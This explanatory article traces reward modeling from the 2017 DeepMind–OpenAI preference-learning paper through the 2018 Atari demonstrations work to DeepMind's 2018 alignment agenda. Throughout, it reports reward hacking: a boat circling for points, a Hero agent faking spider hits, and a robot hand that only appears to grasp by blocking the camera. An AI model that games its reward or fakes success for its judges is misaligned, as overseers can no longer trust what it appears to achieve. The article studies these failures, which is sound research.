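# DeepMind's reward modeling agenda and OpenAI's turn to language models

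## What is reward modeling, and what had the two laboratories done together by 2017?

Reward modeling is a method for training an AI system on a task whose goal nobody can write down exactly. A person gives feedback on samples of the system's behavior. A neural network, the reward model, learns from that feedback to predict how much reward a behavior deserves, and the system then trains to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can. In a joint project in 2017, researchers at two AI laboratories, Google's DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, got the method to work on video games and simulated robots. DeepMind's safety researchers then stayed with games for some time and published a research agenda built on reward modeling in November 2018, while OpenAI's applied the technique to language models, the programs that generate text. In that setting the technique is called reinforcement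 learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems.

### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. In the standard description, which OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* sets out for beginners, an agent interacts with an environment, such as an Atari game. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on the screen, and responds with an action, such as a push of the joystick. It chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, which here is always a neural network. The agent also receives a number called the reward, which is the only thing in the setup that distinguishes good play from bad. The rule that assigns this number is the reward function. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total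 reward over a whole run of play, usually with later rewards counting for a little less than early ones.

Games suit this kind of training because they come with a score, which most useful work lacks. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's later agenda, gives answering emails and running a business as examples of tasks whose objective exists only in the user's intentions. A programmer can try to write a reward function by hand, but this is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the joint paper, gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward must be some function of the robot's sensor readings, and it's not clear which function of camera images and joint angles amounts to a well-scrambled egg. So the programmer rewards something simpler that normally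 accompanies success, and the agent may find a way to earn the reward without succeeding.

### The circling boat and move 37

The best-known case of this comes from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how its researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, even though it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way up the track.

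The agent had learned what its reward function rewarded, since circling earned more than racing. The points for targets were meant to help a player reach the finish, but DeepMind (2020) notes that such intermediate rewards can change which policy is best. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting high reward in a way the designer or user did not intend.

Earlier the same year, in March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had surprised its makers much more pleasantly in a match against the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Its choice for move 37 of the second game went against all conventional teaching. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* credits the move with helping to win the game and gives its probability as 1 in 10,000. According to a text on Google Arts & Culture, that figure was AlphaGo's own estimate of the chance that a player would choose the move.

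Jan Leike, who led DeepMind's work on reward modeling, compared the two cases in a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*. In both, a system did something no human would have done. The difference was that AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which was what people wanted, while the boat was rewarded for points when people wanted it to finish the race. A filter against odd behavior would therefore be the wrong remedy, since it would block move 37 as well as the boat's behavior in the lagoon.

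The same objection applies, though less strongly, to demonstrations. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, which the policy can learn to imitate. OpenAI suggested this as one way to correct the boat's behavior, since nearly every human player would head for the finish line, and it probably would have worked. But an imitator can't get much better than the person it copies, as Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) note in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. AlphaGo began by copying expert games, but it surpassed them because it then played against itself with a reward for winning. Somebody also has to be able to do the task, and for a simulated robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's, there may be nobody who can.

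It is often easier to judge whether a task has been done than to do it. In the interview, Leike said he could watch a video and tell whether an agent had done a backflip, though he couldn't do one himself. If that holds for a task, a person's judgments can supply the goal and reinforcement learning can find a way to reach it, possibly one the person would never have thought of.

### From two clips to a reward

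The 2017 system used preference learning, which means training from judgments about which of two behaviors is better. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. The reward comes from the reward model, since the agent never sees the game's score.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, out of the recorded behavior and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or clicks "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair.
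3. The reward model trains on all the choices collected so far, and the policy goes on learning from the updated version.

The person compares clips rather than giving them numerical scores, because Christiano and colleagues had found that people compare much more consistently than they score. The person sees only some of the agent's behavior, since watching all of it would be impractical for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

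What remains is to turn choices into numbers. The reward model $\hat r$ assigns a reward to each step, given the observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$. Adding up the steps gives a total for each clip. The probability that the person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is then

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

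This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Here, the difference between two clips' total rewards gives the chance that a person picks one over the other, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

If the reward model gives the first clip a total of 2 and the second a total of 1, the formula yields $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the judge prefers the first clip. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice. If the judge picks the first clip, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the judge picks the second, which the model gave a 27% chance, the loss is about 1.31. The correction is also larger in the second case, where training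 narrows the gap between the totals in proportion to 0.73, than in the first, where it widens the gap in proportion to 0.27. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, which moves the totals closer together.

Over thousands of comparisons, these small adjustments distribute reward across individual moments, even though no one judged a moment by itself. If people keep preferring clips in which an enemy ship explodes, the steps around the explosion are what those clips have in common, and the reward model learns to give those steps higher reward. Only differences in reward matter, because adding the same constant to every step's reward changes no prediction for clips of equal length. The researchers therefore rescaled the output to a fixed average and spread before training the policy on it.

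Christiano and colleagues also changed the formula to assume a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. People sometimes misclick even when the right answer is obvious, but the original formula treats an error about two very different clips as almost impossible. In the example, the change lowers the 73% to 71%. It matters more at the extremes. When the totals are ten points apart, a single wrong click would produce a loss of about 10 under the original formula and at most about 3 under the corrected one.

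Reward modeling still depended on a deeper assumption, that one number can represent how much a person likes something. In his RLHF Book lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Nathan Lambert calls Bradley-Terry the backbone of reward modeling, but he also says that real preferences break the assumption because they drift during labeling, depend on framing, and have several dimensions. These problems hardly matter when the question is whether the ship got shot.

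### The 2017 experiments

Six people wrote the paper. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown did the work at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind, according to DeepMind's announcement by Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*. (In the conference version, Christiano, Leike and colleagues list Brown at Google Brain, with a note that the work dates from Brown's time at OpenAI.)

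Several groups had already trained agents from human rankings, but on much smaller problems and often with features that the researchers had picked by hand. It was unclear whether the idea could work with deep neural networks, which need enormous amounts of experience. Christiano has since recalled that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical. He first thought of having a program give the feedback, to show that a practical amount would be enough. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that using real human feedback from the start would be more compelling.

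The paper's tests covered eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper move forward, and seven Atari games. In each, the researchers knew the true reward but hid it from the agent, so that they could measure how well the agent did without it. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also hid the signal that an episode had ended, because the agent could learn that falling is bad from runs that stop when the robot falls over. They compared human feedback with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, and with a synthetic oracle, a program that stands in for the human judge and always prefers the clip with more true reward.

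Most of the human judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They got a sentence or two about each task, and for Atari they were told to play the game for five minutes first. Their instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen". They took three to five seconds per answer on average, and a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning on every task. With 1,400 comparisons from the oracle, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also high for behavior that usually leads to success. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they worked clearly better. The instructions for Ant asked people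 to favor a robot standing upright, which helped the agent learn.

Atari was harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, Christiano and colleagues saw substantial learning in most games but a very mixed picture against ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 oracle comparisons matched or nearly matched training on the true score |
| Seaquest | The oracle eventually got near that level, more slowly |
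| Qbert | The same with the oracle; with human judges the agent never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Clear improvement, but the oracle never reached that level |
| Enduro | Human judges beat training on the true score |

Enduro is a driving game in which the agent has to overtake other cars, and random exploration rarely gets it past one. The human judges rewarded any progress toward passing, which gave the agent feedback to learn from. DeepMind's announcement was blunter than the paper about the weak results, with Leike and colleagues writing that the system failed to work at all in Qbert and Breakout. The human results also come from a single run per task, while the other curves average three or five runs, and an author judged two of the robot tasks because time was short. The results show that the method can work with human judges, but they are too limited to rank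 those judges against the oracle game by game.

The backflip became the project's best-known example. It has no standard reward, so the researchers could judge the result only by watching it. The hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that its researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and that the robot they trained on it flipped less elegantly. They used the comparison method to train another robot to move forward on one leg (800 comparisons) and an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them (about 1,300). The researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviors themselves, so the backflip is evidence that comparisons can convey a goal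 that is hard to program, but weaker evidence that any untrained person could have conveyed it.

### Two ways to go wrong

The most consequential finding came from a variation in which the researchers collected all the feedback at the start, then trained the policy on a frozen reward model, which received no further corrections. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up endless volleys with the opponent. According to Leike and colleagues, this happens because the policy keeps changing and reaches situations that no judge has seen. The reward model has to estimate their value, and where the estimate is too high, the policy learns to seek those situations out. Online feedback, which is given during training, catches this because the strange new behavior soon appears in the clips that people judge.

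That remedy depends on a judge who can see what is wrong. OpenAI also reported on a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The reward model had learned the judges' opinion correctly, so more comparisons from the same judges would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers addressed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that people could estimate depth.

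Cost was no longer the obstacle it had seemed. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run took about $25 of computing and about $36 of human labor, based on five hours at the US minimum wage. Judges saw less than 1% of the agent's behavior, and roughly half a percent under the paper's Atari settings (5,500 pairs of 25-step clips out of 50 million steps). Because labor already cost about as much as computing, asking the judges fewer questions would have saved little. By mid-2017 Christiano was trying a first prototype with language models. The two laboratories' next joint paper, in 2018, returned to Atari to see what demonstrations could add.

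## How did DeepMind's Atari system combine demonstrations with preferences, and where did it fail?

The 2017 system learned from comparisons alone. In November 2018 Ibarz and colleagues, four researchers at DeepMind and two at OpenAI, set out to fix two weaknesses in it. The first was exploration. A new policy presses buttons more or less at random, so in a game where random play achieves nothing, the clips contain no good behavior for the judge to prefer. The second was that each comparison provides little information, at most one bit and less when the answer is easy to predict. Ibarz and colleagues put the rate at a few hundred bits per person per hour, which is consistent with the roughly 750 comparisons an hour they assumed a judge would make.

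Demonstrations help with both. Someone playing an Atari game picks one of 18 joystick actions about 15 times a second, so a few minutes of play contain thousands of choices. The recording also shows how to reach rewards that random play might never find. But a system that only imitates a person can't get much better than that person, so Ibarz and colleagues kept the comparisons too.

### How the policy learns from a recording

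The learning algorithm was DQfD, which Hester, Vecerik and colleagues had developed at DeepMind for agents that can see the true reward (*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, 2017). For each action $a$, the network estimates a value $Q(o,a)$, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action on seeing the screen $o$, with later rewards discounted. The agent takes the action with the highest value, apart from a small share of random moves (10% at the start, 1% after the first 100,000 steps). The 2017 system had used a different kind of algorithm, A3C, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

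Training reduces a sum of three terms, with weights $\lambda$ that set how much each one counts:

$$J(Q) = J_{\text{reward}}(Q) + \lambda_2 J_E(Q) + \lambda_3 J_{L2}(Q)$$

The reward term makes the values consistent with the rewards and with one another. An action's value should equal the reward that follows it plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the reward is 1, the best next action has a value of 10 and the discount is 0.99, the value should be 10.9. The loss grows with the square of the gap between this target and the network's estimate. The system applies this rule over one step and over three, because the three-step version carries the effect of a reward back to earlier moments faster.

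The imitation term, $J_E$, applies only to steps from demonstrations. Writing $a_E$ for the action the expert took, it is

$$J_E(Q) = \max_a\,[Q(o,a) + l(a_E,a)] - Q(o,a_E)$$

Here $l$ is a margin, equal to 0 for the expert's own action and 1 for every other action. Suppose the expert jumped, and the network assigns a value of 5 to jumping and 4.6 to walking left. Adding the margin to walking left gives 5.6, so the loss is 5.6 − 5 = 0.6. The loss reaches zero only when the network's value for every other action is at least 1 lower than its value for jumping. The last term, $J_{L2}$, penalizes large network weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorize a small set of recordings.

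Hester and colleagues explain why training needs both the reward term and the imitation term. Demonstrations cover a narrow part of a game and leave out most of the possible actions, so the data can't show what those actions are worth. Because the reward term always uses the value of the best next action, on its own it would pick whichever of these arbitrary values was highest and pass it back to earlier moments. The imitation term's margin keeps those values down. A network trained only on the margin would copy the expert, but its values would be inconsistent from one moment to the next, so reinforcement learning would have no sound basis for improving it. When Hester and colleagues removed the imitation term in Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly.

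The algorithm trains on a memory that holds the agent's latest million steps and the demonstrations. The system never deletes the demonstrations and samples them disproportionately often. In the version that Ibarz and colleagues built, the memory stores no rewards. The current reward model scores the steps each time training draws a batch, so a correction to the reward model also changes what the policy learns from old experience.

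### The training protocol, step by step

A full run goes through these stages:

1. The policy trains on the demonstrations alone, for 20,000 batches. The reward model is still untrained and outputs small random numbers, so the policy learns from the imitation term.
2. The imitating policy plays the game, and the system cuts 500 pairs of clips out of the recording at random. Each clip is 25 steps long, or about 1.7 seconds.
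3. The annotator, a person or a program, compares the clips in each pair, with the same choice of answers as in 2017.
4. In some runs the system adds automatic labels. It pairs each of the 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as the better one, which yields 1,000 extra labels without any human work.
5. The reward model trains on these labels for 50,000 batches.
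6. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches. This time the reward term has meaningful rewards to work with.
7. The main loop runs for 500 rounds. In each, the policy plays 100,000 steps against a fixed reward model, the annotator labels new random pairs of clips, and the reward model trains for another 6,250 batches.

The reward model uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as in 2017. It also keeps the assumption that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability $\hat P$ becomes $0.9\hat P + 0.05$.

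A network trained on images from scratch can easily overfit a few thousand labels, so Ibarz and colleagues added noise to the images and held back more than a third of the labels to check for overfitting. When the model did much worse on those labels than on the rest, the system automatically raised the penalty on large weights. Ibarz and colleagues chose clips for labeling at random. The 2017 system had trained several reward models and picked pairs of clips on which they disagreed, but here that method worked no better and slowed down the updates.

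Labeling slows during training, from roughly 50 new pairs per round to about five by the end of the full schedule, by the formula Ibarz and colleagues give. Human annotators labeled clips only about every six hours, or every 12 rounds, so the policy could train for over a million steps before anyone checked its behavior. At that pace, a full run would take about ten days.

### Nine games and a simulated judge

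Six of the nine games came from the 2017 paper: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest. Ibarz and colleagues added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are hard to explore, and dropped Space Invaders because they had no demonstrations for it. They reused Hester and colleagues' demonstrations, in which an expert game tester played each game three to nine times. At 15 steps a second, the demonstrations amount to between 12 and 84 minutes of play per game. As in 2017, the agents saw neither the score nor any signal that a life or a game had ended.

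Ibarz and colleagues tested four setups: imitation alone, preferences alone, demonstrations with preferences, and demonstrations with preferences and automatic labels. They ran each setup that used preferences on four schedules, with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. They repeated each experiment three times, for 50 million steps per run. A person labeling 750 pairs an hour would need about nine hours for the full schedule, which comes to roughly $65 at the minimum wage Christiano and colleagues had used in their estimate. The full schedule covers 6,800 pairs of 25-step clips, or 340,000 steps, about 0.7% of the agent's experience.

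A synthetic oracle provided most of the labels, using the game's hidden score. In this design, it supplied over a million labels, which would have taken people about 1,400 hours. Using an oracle also made failures easier to diagnose. If an agent trained on human labels plays badly, the reward model may have failed to fit the labels, the policy may have failed to maximize the learned reward, or the labeler may have made mistakes or wanted something other than a high score. With an oracle, only the first two are possible. Ibarz and colleagues could also add wrong labels at a chosen rate and measure the damage.

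The oracle was an imperfect stand-in for the score, though. Because the agent saw one endless game, the oracle applied a small penalty whenever a game ended, except in Pong. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, this penalty was too small. According to Ibarz and colleagues, an agent that stayed underwater gained more from the extra shooting time than it lost when the game ended, so it never learned to surface, and its scores stayed low in every setup.

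### What demonstrations and preferences achieved

Ibarz and colleagues report in their abstract that the method beat imitation learning in seven of nine games. In their discussion, they link this result to the smallest schedule, which gave agents about 1,000 preference labels in addition to demonstrations. The imitation agents had only demonstrations. When the larger schedules are included, their results show that the combination beat imitation in every game except Private Eye. In six games, it did so under every condition they tried.

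Imitation alone was a weak baseline. In experiments by Hester and colleagues, it did worse than the demonstrator in all 42 games, often by a wide margin. In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, the demonstrator lost by an average of 8 points and the imitating network by about 20. Hester and colleagues note that the network often couldn't reproduce the demonstrator's choices even on the recordings it had trained on. The table also compares the learned reward with training on the true reward, which is a harder test.

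| Game | Tester's average | Imitation alone (Hester and colleagues) | Demonstrations, 6,800 oracle labels and automatic labels (Ibarz and colleagues) | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 366 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
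| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward beat the true one only in Pong and Private Eye. It's hard to say how much of the gap in the other seven games comes from the reward model, because two other differences favor the true reward. The agents in the last column saw a reward at every step, and Ibarz and colleagues write that these agents would do very poorly if they saw it for only 1% of steps, although they give no figures. The last column also matches the scores that Hester and colleagues reported from the best stretch of three million steps in runs of 200 million, which were four times as long.

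Demonstrations mattered most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. One demonstrated game was typically enough to improve performance significantly, and half of the demonstrations gave about the same scores as all of them.

With preferences alone, the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. *Agent57* (2020), a later DeepMind paper, names both as hard exploration games, in which hundreds of actions can pass before the first reward. Agents that learn from the true score can have the same problem. Hester and colleagues had trained a similar agent on the true score of Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations, and it averaged 0.1 points. With both demonstrations and preferences, the agent scored about 3,000 in that game, although the tester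 scored eleven times that.

In Private Eye, the agent did much worse with demonstrations and preferences together than with imitation alone. Most clips from games like this contain no reward, so the oracle labels most pairs as ties, and the reward model has little to learn from. Automatic labels raised the agent's score to about 52,000, higher than with either imitation or training on the true reward. This may be because they gave the reward model hundreds of definite preferences from the start, all in favor of the tester's play. The labels also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, but they hurt performance in Breakout because the tester never used the game's best tactic, which is to open a tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball behind them.

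In Enduro, however, demonstrations hurt, because the tester was not very good at the game. Agents with 6,800 oracle labels and no demonstrations scored about 1,600, well above the 1,200 in the table, and agents in every preference setup beat the tester. The 2017 system, which used oracle labels and A3C, had scored zero in Enduro, so its failure there came more from how the policy learned than from the comparisons. The change of algorithm lowered scores in Beamrider, where the new agents scored 3,000 to 4,000 without demonstrations, compared with about 10,000 in 2017.

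Pong needed very few oracle labels in any setup. Ibarz and colleagues report superhuman play, meaning better than the tester's, only in Pong and Enduro. The tester was easy to beat in Pong, having never won a game. They don't count Breakout as superhuman, although its average score of 85 is also above the tester's best of 79. The Breakout runs varied widely depending on whether the agent discovered the tunnel.

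A single comparison also doesn't show how much better one clip is than the other. The label is the same whether a clip worth 10 points is compared with one worth 11 or one worth 100. The reward model can learn the size of the difference only if its training data happens to include other pairs that link the two clips through rewards in between. Ibarz and colleagues give this as a second reason for the poor scores in Seaquest, where collecting divers and bringing them to the surface earns far more than shooting enemies.

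### Policies trained on frozen reward models

The Pong agents of 2017 that volleyed forever had already shown that a policy can learn the wrong behavior from a frozen reward model. Ibarz and colleagues tested this in all nine games. They took the reward model from the best run of each successful experiment, froze it and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game than the one trained alongside the reward model, even though having a finished reward model from the start should have made its task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward kept climbing while the real score collapsed.

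The clearest example is from Hero, where the player earns points for shooting spiders with a laser. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike described an agent that stood next to a spider, started to shoot and then turned around, so the shot went the other way. The reward model still gave it the reward for a hit. Because the spider survived, the agent could keep repeating the move and collecting the reward.

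The other two exploits were similar. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, describes an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that earned reward by appearing about to grab a key, and one in Private Eye that earned it by appearing about to catch a suspect.

All three exploits come from poor timing in the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues found that learned and true rewards generally matched well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25. A label covers a whole clip, and in an ordinary clip the shot and the dead spider appear together, so the reward model can fit the label by rewarding the moments just before the hit. This is harmless as long as those moments always lead to a hit, but a new policy can learn to produce the approach without the hit and still get the reward. Mistakes by judges probably played no part. The human-labeled experiments had only one run each, so a reward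 model chosen as the best of several runs must have been trained on the oracle's labels.

Online feedback repaired these faults, as it had in Pong. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw exploits during online training too, especially when labels contained errors. The score fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, but then recovered. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

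This is good evidence for keeping a judge involved throughout training, at least in Atari, where a bad stretch only wastes computing time. But it also means that the reward model at the end of a successful run is an incomplete description of the task. It's accurate enough for the policy that trained with it, but may not be for another policy.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues later studied this problem directly in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They found that learned rewards could fail to train new policies from scratch, both in simple grid-like tasks and in continuous control. How badly the rewards failed depended on the design of the reward model and the mix of behavior in its training data. Most earlier work had judged a reward model only by the policy trained alongside it, which can hide the failure. McKinney and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely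 test reward models by training new policies.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a better outcome for a different approach, which uses feedback to add corrections to an existing but flawed reward function. New policies trained on the repaired rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The paper still recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair, because the repaired reward may stop working if training continues longer.

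### Why human labels often did worse

Ibarz and colleagues tested human labels, together with demonstrations, on the full and half schedules. Human feedback did better than the oracle only in Beamrider. The results were about the same in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. People might have been expected to do better in the hardest games, because they can favor an agent that seems to be making progress before it scores any points, while the oracle uses only the score. This had helped in Enduro in 2017.

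Some of this was labeling error. The contractors labeled between 5% and 10% of pairs wrongly. The reward model allowed for 10% of answers being random, which amounts to 5% wrong labels because a random answer is right half the time, so the real error rate was at or above that allowance. Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by adding deliberate mistakes to the oracle's labels. At these rates, scores barely fell in most games but dropped significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. That game has so few informative pairs that a handful of bad labels probably has a large effect.

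The rest came from judges who wanted something other than points. They were instructed to judge only the outcome visible in the clips, but they also tried to encourage behavior they thought would lead to later success, which researchers call reward shaping. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball on purpose, because the restart offered an easy hit.

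Judges also preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues had expected this to help exploration, but it created what they call "reward pits", where the agent repeats the same fruitless behavior. For example, if the reward model gives reward for moving toward a door, an agent can get more reward by repeatedly approaching the door and stepping back than by going through it. Other researchers had already found that people are bad at shaping rewards. Leike and colleagues add that people tend to adjust their feedback to the agent's current behavior, so they may praise a behavior early on but not later.

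Online feedback helps less here than it did with the spider in Hero, because if judges sincerely prefer an agent that hits the ball, more labels will confirm that preference. More labels did help in Pong, where the agent improved significantly with the larger human schedule, so errors and too little data must have been part of the problem there. The recordings guided exploration more reliably, because a person playing the game has to continue through the door to get the points. These results come from one human-labeled run for each game and schedule, so they can show how judges go wrong but not how often.

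### Ideas that didn't help

Ibarz and colleagues also list unsuccessful experiments, several of which aimed to get more out of each label. Because the policy and the reward model both have to learn to recognize objects on the screen, the researchers tried sharing weights between the two networks and copying weights from the policy to the reward model, but both made training unstable. Starting the reward model from part of a network trained on ordinary photographs gave slight gains in a few games. A method for learning from the millions of unlabeled screens brought little improvement and more instability. Giving the reward model the agent's actions as well as the screen made no difference.

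They also tried distributional reinforcement learning, in which the policy predicts a range of outcomes instead of an average. They hoped this would make the policy less sensitive to the scale of its rewards, but couldn't get it to train stably. Asking annotators to compare two clips from the demonstrations made no difference.

The most informative failure came from the imitation term, which keeps the policy close to the tester's play even where the tester plays badly. Ibarz and colleagues therefore tried phasing it out during training. Scores rose in Enduro, as they had hoped, but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the demonstrations.

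The researchers discovered by accident how much the agents depended on the demonstrations. They had blacked out the score in both the demonstrations and the agent's own screens, and at one point the black patches didn't quite line up. That small difference brought scores down to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. Adding noise and stronger regularization to make the agent more robust only hurt its performance.

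## What did DeepMind's 2018 research agenda claim?

In November 2018, the same month as the Atari paper, Leike and colleagues set out what it would take to extend reward modeling from games to tasks like software engineering. They called this a research direction and warned readers not to treat it as a plan that would produce aligned agents if carried out. They aimed to identify the questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling scales.

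### One agent and one user

Leike and colleagues wanted to solve what they called the agent alignment problem, which is how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Their formal version replaces the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning with some way for the user to tell the agent what they want. The definition leaves the method open, so the user could provide demonstrations, comparisons, numerical ratings or a handwritten reward function. A policy solves the problem if its behavior matches what the user intended, so two users may need different policies in the same environment.

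The agenda does not address whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh users against each other, or when an agent should disobey. Leike and colleagues call these questions the "preference payload". In the talk slides *Scalable agent alignment*, Leike (2019) called them important but again set them aside. Leike and colleagues claim that the method works for any user's preferences and under any ethical or legal framework, as long as the user can supply enough feedback.

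A solution had to meet three requirements. It had to be scalable, meaning that it would keep working for agents that outperform people at a wide range of tasks. It had to be economical, because if aligned agents cost more or perform worse, developers have a reason to build unaligned ones. And it had to be pragmatic. Leike and colleagues wanted something good enough to use even if some problems remained unsolved, just as physicists understand enough to fly to the moon without having unified gravity with the other forces. They asked only for confidence that new systems are more aligned than current ones. That is a modest standard for superhuman agents, since a system can be better aligned than the last one and still not be safe enough for its extra power.

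### Separating what from how

In reward modeling, the reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it. The main benefit for the user is that the reinforcement learning algorithm handles credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions produced a result. For example, a user can judge a Go player on the outcome alone, whereas rewarding individual moves would require knowing which ones were good.

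Leike and colleagues contrast reward modeling with methods in which a person rates each action and the agent maximizes only its immediate reward. Such an agent might be safer, because it has no incentive to carry out long-term plans, but the person's understanding of the task limits how ingenious the agent can be.

Separating the reward model from the policy also lets researchers tell which of them is faulty, and substitute a more capable agent when one becomes available. But the problems with frozen reward models in Atari suggest that a more capable agent would still need ongoing user feedback.

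### Can a model learn what the user wants?

The agenda rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn the user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". Leike and colleagues argue for this by analogy. Most people learn what others want, and neural networks have learned other concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when given enough labeled examples. They acknowledge that networks do badly on data unlike their training data and on adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to fool them. They consider these problems relevant to the assumption but compatible with it.

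The analogy with cats and dogs is weakest here, because a reward model's mistakes matter more than a classifier's. A classifier that mostly sees ordinary photographs can make a few mistakes without much harm, but a policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, as with the spider in Hero. High average accuracy therefore isn't enough, and Leike and colleagues give no figure for what would be enough.

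It also matters what the model learns from. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's reward function from their behavior, but Leike and colleagues point out that behavior alone can't determine it. A reward function that gives every outcome zero, for example, makes any behavior optimal, so it fits whatever the person does. Behavior is also an inefficient way to communicate. It's easier to tell an agent that you want coffee at eight every morning than to make it at eight for several days while the agent watches. The assumption is more plausible when the user is actively trying to communicate what they want.

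### Is it easier to evaluate than to do?

The second assumption is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. "Easier" could mean that it takes less labor or fewer insights, or it could have a technical meaning from complexity theory. For example, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

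For support, Leike and colleagues point to the widespread belief that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have answers that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. This support is limited because it leaves open whether the hard tasks people care about have checkable answers.

The agenda gives one kind of exception, tasks with very few possible outcomes. If an agent can answer only yes or no, judging the answer takes about as much work as finding it. Leike and colleagues respond that the assumption holds again if the user also wants an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. That works only if the user can recognize a wrong explanation that sounds convincing. They raise the same worry about debate, a rival proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. They ask whether people could judge accurately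 if the debaters were better at persuasion and deception.

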